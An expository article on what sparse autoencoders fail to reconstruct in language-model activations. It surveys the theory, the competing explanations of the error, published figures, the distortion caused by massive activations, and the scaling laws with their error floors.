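# What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and whether it counts against a complete list of features

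## Features, sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. It rebuilds each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, but in practice the sum never matches the state exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error. Researchers disagree about its causes. The list may lack properties that the model represents, the autoencoder may fit badly, or the model may carry signals that no such list could hold. The cause matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks from their inner parts, because the field's more ambitious programme requires a complete list of what a model represents.

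### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Trying to interpret an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

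Directions in the space of activations are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The best-known case comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalised from cases like this to the *linear representation hypothesis*. Suppose that the network represents various properties of its input, its *features*, and that each feature $i$ has a direction $y_i$. A feature present at strength $w_i$ contributes $w_i y_i$ to the activation $x$, and the contributions add:

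$$x = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + w_3 y_3 + \dots$$

The hypothesis constrains only this last step. The strengths, such as how French a passage is, can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways. The formula also makes the notion of a feature look clearer than it is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

Chris Olah, one of the co-authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 wording had combined two claims. The first is that features add together, and that a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. The second is that each feature occupies a single direction. A standard SAE assumes both, but Olah thinks the first is much deeper, and a feature spread over several dimensions could satisfy it.

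A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use *superposition*, representing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small spurious readings. In one toy model, five features had to pass through two dimensions. The model kept only the two most important when all five were present on every input, but stored more than two, along overlapping directions, when the features were sparse.

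In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so that the activation is the first minus the second. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$. A decoder that uses the sign of the activation fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$ it recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers 50 percent however rare the features are.

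Superposition does not by itself cause reconstruction error. Overlap between feature directions makes their strengths hard to read, but the right directions at the right strengths would still add up to the activation exactly. These are hard to find because, with more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the only reason to prefer one is the assumption that few features are active at once.

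### How the autoencoder works

For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a bias, multiplies by a matrix, adds another bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives $M$ strengths, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the activation space, and adds up the results. A column together with its strength is a *latent*. Many papers also call latents "features", but a latent is part of the researcher's dictionary, and nothing in the equations guarantees that it corresponds to a feature of the network.

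Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two terms, one for the error and one for the number or size of the active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the sparsity penalty counts relative to reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 norm for $S$, which here is the sum of the strengths. The L1 norm gives training a usable gradient, but it penalises the strength of active latents as well as their number. If a latent's direction has unit length and overlaps with no other, and its feature is present at strength $s$, then the best value $a$ for the latent minimises $(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$. The minimum is at $a = s - \lambda/2$. So every active latent is too small by $\lambda/2$, an underestimate usually called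 shrinkage, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ is missing from the reconstruction even though the dictionary contains it.

Two later designs enforce sparsity without the L1 norm. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, a function that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This enforces sparsity directly, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. The drawback is that $k$ is the same for every token, whether its activation contains few features or many.

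JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$ instead:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an encoder returns 3 when a feature is present and, because of interference, up to 0.2 when it is absent. A ReLU lets the 0.2 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes the false positive but also reduces the 3 to 2.8. A threshold of 0.2 removes the false positive and leaves the 3 unchanged. The penalty in this design is the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the *average* loss would change with the threshold, using the encoder outputs very close to it.

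Neither design makes the encoder powerful. It is still one matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, while finding the sparsest sum exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder simple partly because they worried that a more powerful iterative search might recover features from the activation that the network itself cannot access. Some error may therefore result from that choice, even where the dictionary's directions are right.

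### Measuring the error

A reconstruction error figure means little without the dictionary size and L0. The *dictionary size*, or width, is $M$, the number of latents. *L0* is the average number of latents active per token, which in a TopK autoencoder is $k$. Raising either makes reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent if its directions were spread densely through the space, but it would reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

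Published widths vary widely. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had 512 latents and their largest 131,072. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on activations of GPT-4, and Shi and colleagues list one with 34 million for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. These widths are not counts of features, partly because some latents are dead, meaning that they have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. By that criterion, as many as 90 percent of latents died without precautions, and 7 percent died in the 16-million-latent dictionary. Live latents may also overlap or divide one feature among them, so Shi and colleagues treat width as a setting that the researcher chooses, separate from the unknown number of features.

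The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) puts the error on a common scale. It divides the mean squared error by the total variance of the activations, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than returning the mean activation every time. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio under the name "normalised mean squared error".

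### What the error can contain

Let $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ be feature directions of unit length at right angles to one another, and let one token's activation be $3y_1 + 1y_2 + 0.5y_3$. The dictionary has latents for $y_1$ and $y_2$ but none for $y_3$, and a bias set too low makes the encoder return 2.8 for $y_1$. The reconstruction is $2.8y_1 + 1y_2$, and the error is

$$e = x - \hat{x} = 0.2y_1 + 0.5y_3$$

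The error's squared length is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$. The activation's squared length is $9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25$, so the autoencoder has missed 2.8 percent of it. (FVU is similar, but it averages over many tokens and measures the activations from their mean.) The error has two causes. The missing feature accounts for 0.25 of the 0.29, and a larger dictionary might find it. The other 0.04 comes from poor fitting, which a better encoder would fix but more latents would not.

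If a tighter sparsity limit allowed the same dictionary only one latent per token, and it gave $y_1$ its correct coefficient of 3, the error would be $1y_2 + 0.5y_3$, or 12 percent of the squared length. Most of that would come from $y_2$, a feature the dictionary already has.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. They model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a remainder, $\text{Dense}(x)$, and suppose that the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, with approximate directions $\hat{y}_i$ and approximate strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves three terms:

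$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

The paper's appendix writes the last difference in the opposite order; the order here follows from defining the error as activation minus reconstruction. In the example, $0.5y_3$ comes from the absent feature, the dense component is zero, and $0.2y_1$ is the introduced term. Besides shrinkage, the introduced term includes errors from slightly wrong directions, latents that activate when they shouldn't, and features whose latents didn't activate because the sparsity limit left no room for them.

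The dense component is the part of an activation that is present on most tokens and does not reduce to a few directions. It could include random noise or information that the network stores in a nonlinear code. If this component is nonzero, features make up only part of an activation, which contradicts what Lewis Smith's post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) calls the strong feature hypothesis. Shi and colleagues rightly add that the dense component is a proposed explanation of the error, and that writing down the formula does not isolate it in a trained model.

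The formula also assumes that learned latents match features cleanly, which may not be true in real dictionaries. For example, a latent for a common feature may partly cover a rare neighbouring feature, and it is then unclear whether the uncovered part of the rare feature counts as absent or as badly fitted. So although the terms are clear as concepts, they are harder to separate in a trained SAE.

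Engels and colleagues call all of $e$ the "dark matter" of the autoencoder. Olah had earlier used the phrase, in the same Anthropic update, for features so rare that no dictionary may ever extract them. Those features would belong only to the absent term.

Researchers observe only the sum of the three terms. In the example, that sum is a vector of length 0.54, and other explanations fit it equally well. Perhaps $y_1$ was actually present at 2.8, the encoder read it correctly, and the dictionary lacks a single feature of strength 0.54 that points along $0.37y_1 + 0.93y_3$. Perhaps the vector is noise. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from one token's error, but comparing many tokens can help. A shortfall on $y_1$ should appear whenever $y_1$ is active, a missing feature should appear and disappear with the property it represents, and a dense component should be present on nearly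 every token.

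## The argument from unexplained error to an incomplete list of features

Researchers often take reconstruction error as evidence that a dictionary is incomplete. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. Every activation is a sum of a few directions from one finite list, plus noise too small to matter.
2. If that is true, a large and well-trained SAE will reconstruct activations almost exactly.
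3. In practice, SAEs leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained.
4. Therefore the dictionaries are missing part of the list, or there is no such list.

The conclusion is too narrow because the words "well-trained" in step 2 cover several conditions. If any of them fails, an SAE can leave a large error even though the list exists and the dictionary contains every feature on it. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the language model GPT-2 small, gives four possible explanations of imperfect reconstruction: poor training, too few active latents per token, a dense or otherwise hard-to-learn part of the signal, and wrong basic assumptions.

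### Conditions that could fail instead

Training may have found poor directions or a poor encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Shi and colleagues report that at many sites the Gated SAE matched a standard SAE's fidelity while using about half as many active latents, mostly because it had learned better directions. The language models were the same in both cases, so the standard SAE's disadvantage came from how it was fitted.

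Even ideal training might not be enough, because the encoder is so simple. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* separates two claims within that hypothesis: that activations are sums of feature directions, and that a linear map can recover the features' strengths. If $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a suitable nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, whereas a single linear map needs close to $k^2$. For 50 active features out of 10 million, ignoring constants, that is roughly 600 dimensions against 2,500. The figure for linear maps does not apply directly to an SAE, because its encoder also has a cut-off.

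The training data matter too. The SAEs in the GPT-2 small study were trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, and at later positions in longer passages they were neither sparse nor accurate. Training on longer passages would probably help, although the study's results do not rule out that such passages are harder to reconstruct.

Nobody knows how many features a typical activation contains, so the choice of L0 is partly a guess. The usual range is about 10 to 60, according to the same study. If L0 is too low, the SAE has to leave out features that its dictionary contains.

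Finally, squared error weights directions by how much they vary, which may have little to do with how much the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which a standard SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's value along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the output and the later activations had only two latents there. The size of the squared error therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much the error matters to the network.

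### Whether anyone could finish the list

Suppose that all of these conditions hold and the error remains. Calling the list incomplete could then mean that it is unfinished, that it is too long to finish in practice, or that there is no unique list. If it is only unfinished, larger dictionaries should eventually complete it. If it is too long, researchers need much more efficient methods, or indirect ways of studying the features they cannot extract. If there is no unique list, it is unclear what a complete dictionary would be.

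Sharkey and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), consider current errors too high. They regard much larger and sparser dictionaries as a feasible remedy, but one that would require a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, already took over 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues also ask whether latents that reconstruct activations so imperfectly are faithful to the model.

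Chris Olah suspects that the list is far too long to finish with present methods. His "dark matter" note for Anthropic's July 2024 update discusses a dictionary that resolved 13 million features in the company's model Claude. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, and infers that there are at least two orders of magnitude more features, each correspondingly rarer. Claude also had information about Olah himself, but the team was nowhere near extracting a feature for him. He adds that there may be large numbers of very rare "memorization features". He thinks features below some frequency may stay out of reach unless a breakthrough makes dictionary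 learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

The estimate is informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It counts latents as features and extends a ratio from one city to everything Claude represents. It also starts from the information the model has learned and does not use reconstruction error.

Rare features like Olah's missing ones could produce a substantial error on most tokens, but only if there are an enormous number of them. If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, leaving it out of a dictionary adds roughly $p s^2$ to the mean squared error. A million features that each occur once in a billion tokens would together affect only about one token in a thousand. A hundred times 13 million features, or 1.3 billion, would average 1.3 per token at the same frequency.

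Features this rare would be hard to extract. Shi and colleagues list two published protocols that train each dictionary on 500 million tokens. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear in such a training set 0.5 times on average.

### Weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

Olah's estimate assumes that a model has a feature for every fact it can recall. Lewis Smith, who was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but wrote in a personal capacity, questions this assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

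Smith separates the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions, from the strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak form well supported. Finding more directions adds to that support but provides little evidence for the strong form, because it does not show that the network uses nothing else.

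According to the strong form, everything the network uses in an activation is a sum of feature directions. Smith notes in the comments below his post that anything left over would have to function like noise. A large reconstruction error is therefore compatible with the strong form as long as the network doesn't use it, and the size of the error doesn't show whether the network does.

Smith takes his alternative to explicit features from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can represent something *tacitly*, by behaving in the right way without any internal item that stands for what it knows. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. Some part of the program must register the choice, but perhaps no part represents the reasons for it. Smith argues that explicit representation has to stop somewhere,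 because a player who chose a move by consulting a mental copy of the board would still have to choose a move on the copy.

Claude might therefore answer a question about an intersection without having a feature for that intersection. This weakens Olah's estimate but does not help explain the reconstruction error, because tacit knowledge may lie in how the layers process activations. A dictionary could then reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no feature for that knowledge.

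Smith identifies a separate assumption, monosemanticity, which holds that each direction represents something people can understand in isolation. A network might keep a counter for some internal procedure, like the counter in a program's loop. The counter could have its own direction but correspond to nothing in the text, so examples of text that activate that direction would not reveal the counter's role.

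If the strong form and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough list of features would describe the model's whole computation. Some AI safety proposals depend on this, because they involve listing every feature and checking whether it is safe. Smith's objection applies mainly to safety guarantees that need a complete list, since researchers can still use a partial list to find examples of worrying behaviour.

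One commenter objected that existing techniques cannot show whether the strong hypothesis is false or whether it is true but people do not understand the features. Smith replied that a structure that clearly serves an algorithmic function but does not fit the feature model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Defenders could still rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature, which he called a common move. In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that a better title would have said the hypothesis "is wrong". He was most confident that versions that include monosemanticity are wrong. He found the claim that networks work mainly with directions, interpretable or not, more defensible, but remained sceptical of that too.

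### Whether there is a unique list

Coloured shapes are a simple case in which the error cannot show which list of features is right. Smith imagines a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes, which represents a red circle by adding "red" to "circle". A dictionary with these six directions reconstructs every object with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, also reconstructs every object, but with only one active latent.

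Both dictionaries have zero error here, but the wrong one, with nine latents, has the lower sparsity penalty. It uses one active latent per input (an L0 of 1), while the six-latent dictionary uses two. If the six directions are perpendicular and of unit length, each combination has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41 for the nine-latent dictionary and 2 for the six-latent one.

Continuous features raise a similar difficulty. In the companion note that separates additivity from one-dimensionality, Olah allows a feature to form a manifold, a continuous shape in several dimensions. Each point on the manifold, scaled up or down, traces a ray that behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. There are infinitely many rays, and none has special status. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, seven latents for the seven days would be only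 one way of dividing the week.

A unique list of manifolds could still exist, and Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt to it with little change. But he thinks a failure of additivity or scaling would force researchers to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

If there is one correct list, separate training runs should converge on it. Smith reads the stronger versions of the hypothesis as predicting this convergence, and knew of no evidence for it even in toy models. The studies that Shi and colleagues review have mixed results. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, and 94 percent of the latents in one had a close match in the other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur between runs carry most of the useful signal.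 The other latents tended to lie within subspaces that do recur, as if the runs had represented the same information along different axes.

Even if runs agreed, that would not be conclusive, because two runs on the same data could share the same artefacts. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* sets a stricter standard, under which a feature of the model should be a property of its weights that a researcher could recognise without access to the full dataset.

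Shi and colleagues call it "ontology mismatch" when a dictionary's latents are the wrong kind of object for what the network represents. They identify five assumptions behind sparse dictionaries: features are linear directions, each has one dimension, few are active at once, each belongs to a single layer, and the data determine them uniquely.

Several of these assumptions could fail without causing any reconstruction error. Many one-dimensional latents can approximate a curve, and a dictionary for one layer can reconstruct that layer accurately while missing how a feature develops across others. Error follows more directly if the sparsity assumption fails. A latent for something present on most tokens incurs the sparsity penalty on most tokens, so leaving that latent out may lower the training loss. Shi and colleagues add that such failures limit what dictionary methods can recover but do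 not refute superposition.

### What perfect reconstruction would leave unexplained

Even a dictionary with no error might not explain an activation space. In *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel proposes a test of understanding in which one person describes an activation space and another has to build a working substitute from the description. The first person explains in words what each feature means and when it is active. The second then places the features along random, nearly perpendicular directions.

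Mendel argues that a model could not use this substitute as well as the original, because the placement of features carries information. In some models, for example, the directions for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Providing the SAE's decoder matrix would reproduce the circle, but Mendel does not count that as an explanation, since nobody understands what the matrix contains. On this view, a complete list of features could still leave part of the model unexplained.

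Mendel considers three forms a better theory might take: a collection of unrelated explanations for particular shapes, a general theory of arrangement added to superposition, or a theory that replaces superposition. To show how a replacement could explain the success of SAEs, he imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. If SAE training works somewhat like clustering, it could find latents for "blue" and "boats" even though the space has no such components and only distance matters. The size of the error bears on his argument indirectly, since he concedes in a footnote that better reconstruction would make this kind of alternative less likely, because any rival theory would have to explain why the SAE does so well.

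One of the researchers who found the circles replied that they had looked at about 2,000 clusters of latents from the language model Mistral 7B and found only the days and months clearly interesting. Their search may have missed other shapes, but it gives little support to the idea that such structure is everywhere. Scherlis, reviewing the post later, agreed with its main point but noticed a loophole, because Mendel allows that a description in terms of superposition might include the correlations between features. The overlaps between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement up to a rotation, so a description that includes them already contains the geometry.

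### Predictions for each kind of test

There are four main explanations for the error. The SAE may lack some features, it may be poorly fitted, the error may contain a dense or computational signal, or the activations may have no discrete features, in which case the latents only divide up something continuous. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* gives an example of a computational signal, proposing that networks store information about how features combine in the same space as the features themselves. More than one explanation can be true of the same SAE. The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation if it accounts for most of the error.

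| Test | Absent features | Fitting fault | Dense or computational signal | No discrete features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the dictionary at fixed L0 | Error keeps falling; new latents respond to properties that no earlier latent covered | Width alone helps little; a better encoder or a higher L0 lowers the error | Error levels off above zero | Error may keep falling, but new latents subdivide or recombine old ones |
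| Predict the error from the activation with a linear map | Partly possible, but less so as the dictionary grows | Mostly impossible, except where the SAE shrinks everything by a similar proportion | Possible at every dictionary size for a linear signal; difficult for a nonlinear code | No definite prediction |
| Remove the error from the running model | Damage mainly where the missing properties matter | Damage shrinks after better fitting at the same width | Damage on most tokens if the network uses the signal; little if it is noise | Damage shrinks gradually as latents divide the space more finely |
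| Train an SAE on data with known features | Error disappears once the dictionary is wide enough for all of them | Error remains even with a wide enough dictionary | Error resembles that of a real model only after researchers add a dense component | Continuous data reproduce the real pattern of error better than discrete data do |
| Examine the geometry | New latents point away from existing ones | The arrangement changes with the training run or SAE design | The error has many dimensions and does not separate into a few directions | Neighbouring latents cover continuous shapes, with arbitrary boundaries |
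| Inspect latents that are active on most tokens | Few such latents, since the missing features are rare | They disappear or change with better training | They recur across runs and track something the network uses | No definite prediction |

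## How much is left over, and how that changes with dictionary size

Published sparse autoencoders leave roughly 20% to 40% of the variance in a large model's activations unexplained. Wider dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the gains shrink as dictionaries grow, and nobody has shown whether the error would eventually reach zero.

### Published figures

Comparable figures are scarce. Shi and colleagues list measurements that papers have reported as "dark matter", and only two of them concern the variance of activations. One is for the dictionaries of three widths that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35. The largest had 34 million latents, but only 12 million of them were alive, according to Gao and colleagues.

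The other figure is a curve for Gemma Scope. Engels and colleagues took the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, chose the one with L0 closest to 60 at each width, and fitted

$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The curve falls from 0.31 at 16,384 latents to 0.22 at 1,048,576. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar law that also takes account of L0. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained much smaller dictionaries on ten models, and the totals they report for nine of these look far better. The table gives two of theirs beside the others; the GPT-4 and Gemma entries are values of the fitted curves.

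| Model and site | Latents | L0 | FVU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | three widths, up to 34 million | not in the survey | at most 0.35 | Templeton and colleagues, in Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-4, five sixths of the way through | 131,072 | 32 | 0.42 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4, same site | 131,072 | 128 | 0.34 | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | about 60 | 0.31 | Engels and colleagues |
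| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1,048,576 | about 60 | 0.22 | Engels and colleagues |
| GPT-2, middle layer | 3,072 | 64 | 0.0044 | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 14,336 | 64 | 0.0004 | Delisle and Tan |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because the papers prepared their data differently. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to the same length and used passages of 64 tokens. Engels and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions, since early tokens are easier to reconstruct. The papers also used different models, and model size affects the error. At a fixed L0, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error in larger models of the GPT-4 family, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly in those models.

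None of this explains the last two rows. Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary of 14,336 latents on five million tokens, and it appears to leave about 1/600 as much unexplained as a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

This happens because the variance of an activation can be concentrated almost entirely in one direction. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. These values can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Their known function is to create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention from other positions when it isn't needed elsewhere.

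These values are so large that they dominate any average of squared distances. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of their models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately therefore scores well even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

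The size of the distortion follows from splitting the error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance that lies along PC1, and let "content" stand for everything outside it. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping that term gives

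$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ was 0.99888 on held-out text, so the ratio should be about 890. The measured ratio was 891.5. The dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

The table gives the results for the nine models. Its last column shows the error after a correction that Delisle and Tan call *bypass*. They subtracted the PC1 component from each activation, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the reconstruction.

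| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Same, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
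| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

Outside PC1, the dictionaries left 11 to 33 percent of the variance unexplained (12 to 33 in the paper's text). They had only four latents per dimension, so better dictionaries should leave less. Even these dictionaries found a good deal of structure. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan described each GPT-2 token by its 64 largest principal components outside PC1, which left 36 percent of the content variance unexplained, compared with 14 percent for the SAE.

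On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlap with PC1, leaving almost none for the content of those tokens. Bypass frees those latents by removing PC1. This cut the content error by a third in Qwen but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other eight models, so competition from massive activations explains very little of what the SAEs for those eight miss. Bypass also has a small built-in advantage because it uses the PC1 coefficient in addition to the 64 latents. When Delisle and Tan reduced the latents to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4 percent of its gain, and the three other models they tested kept 68 to 80 percent.

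Preprocessing mostly determines how much the distortion affects a published figure. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public sets of dictionaries. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so their published totals are close to the content figure. It was 1.49 for a set trained on Pythia models and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's successor to Gemma Scope. At a ratio of 2.1, a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with a total FVU of 0.15 would leave more than 30 percent of the content unexplained.

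Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, had a median ratio of 98.8. Its developers had removed extremely long activations before training but did not state the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed roughly the longest 0.8 percent of their test activations, ratios between 92 and 220 fell to about 1.03. Normalising the activations has a similar effect. For one OpenAI dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on the original GPT-2 activations and 1.03 on the normalised ones. Gao and colleagues normalised their GPT-4 activations in the same way, so the GPT-4 figures are probably not much distorted.

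No single rule for dropping tokens fixes the problem everywhere. Leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 percent at two earlier layers and 11 percent at the last one.

Total FVU can even rank two methods in the wrong order. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on Qwen activations after whitening them, which means rescaling the principal components to vary by similar amounts. Whitening lowered the content error by 39 percent but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

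### The scaling law and its floor

A single FVU cannot show why the error exists, so Gao and colleagues measured how it changes. They trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on GPT-4, with different numbers $k$ of active latents, and continued each run until the error had almost stopped falling. A joint law fitted the results. In the notation of Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, it reads

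$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $L$ is the FVU. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, at a rate set by the exponent $\alpha(k)$. The term $B(k)$ does not depend on width. It is the *floor*, also called the irreducible loss, and represents the error that would remain at that $k$ if the dictionary could grow without limit. For GPT-4 the fitted values were

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

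With 32 active latents, this becomes $L = 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$. At 131,072 latents the shrinking term is 0.22, which gives the total of 0.42 in the first table. Making the dictionary four times wider would cut the shrinking term by 20 percent and leave the 0.199 unchanged. With 128 active latents, the same widening cuts the shrinking term by 26 percent.

Gao and colleagues had assumed that the error would go to zero, because a wide enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. The law would then be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Their measurements bent away from that line, and adding a constant to the law, which puts a floor under the error, improved the fit substantially.

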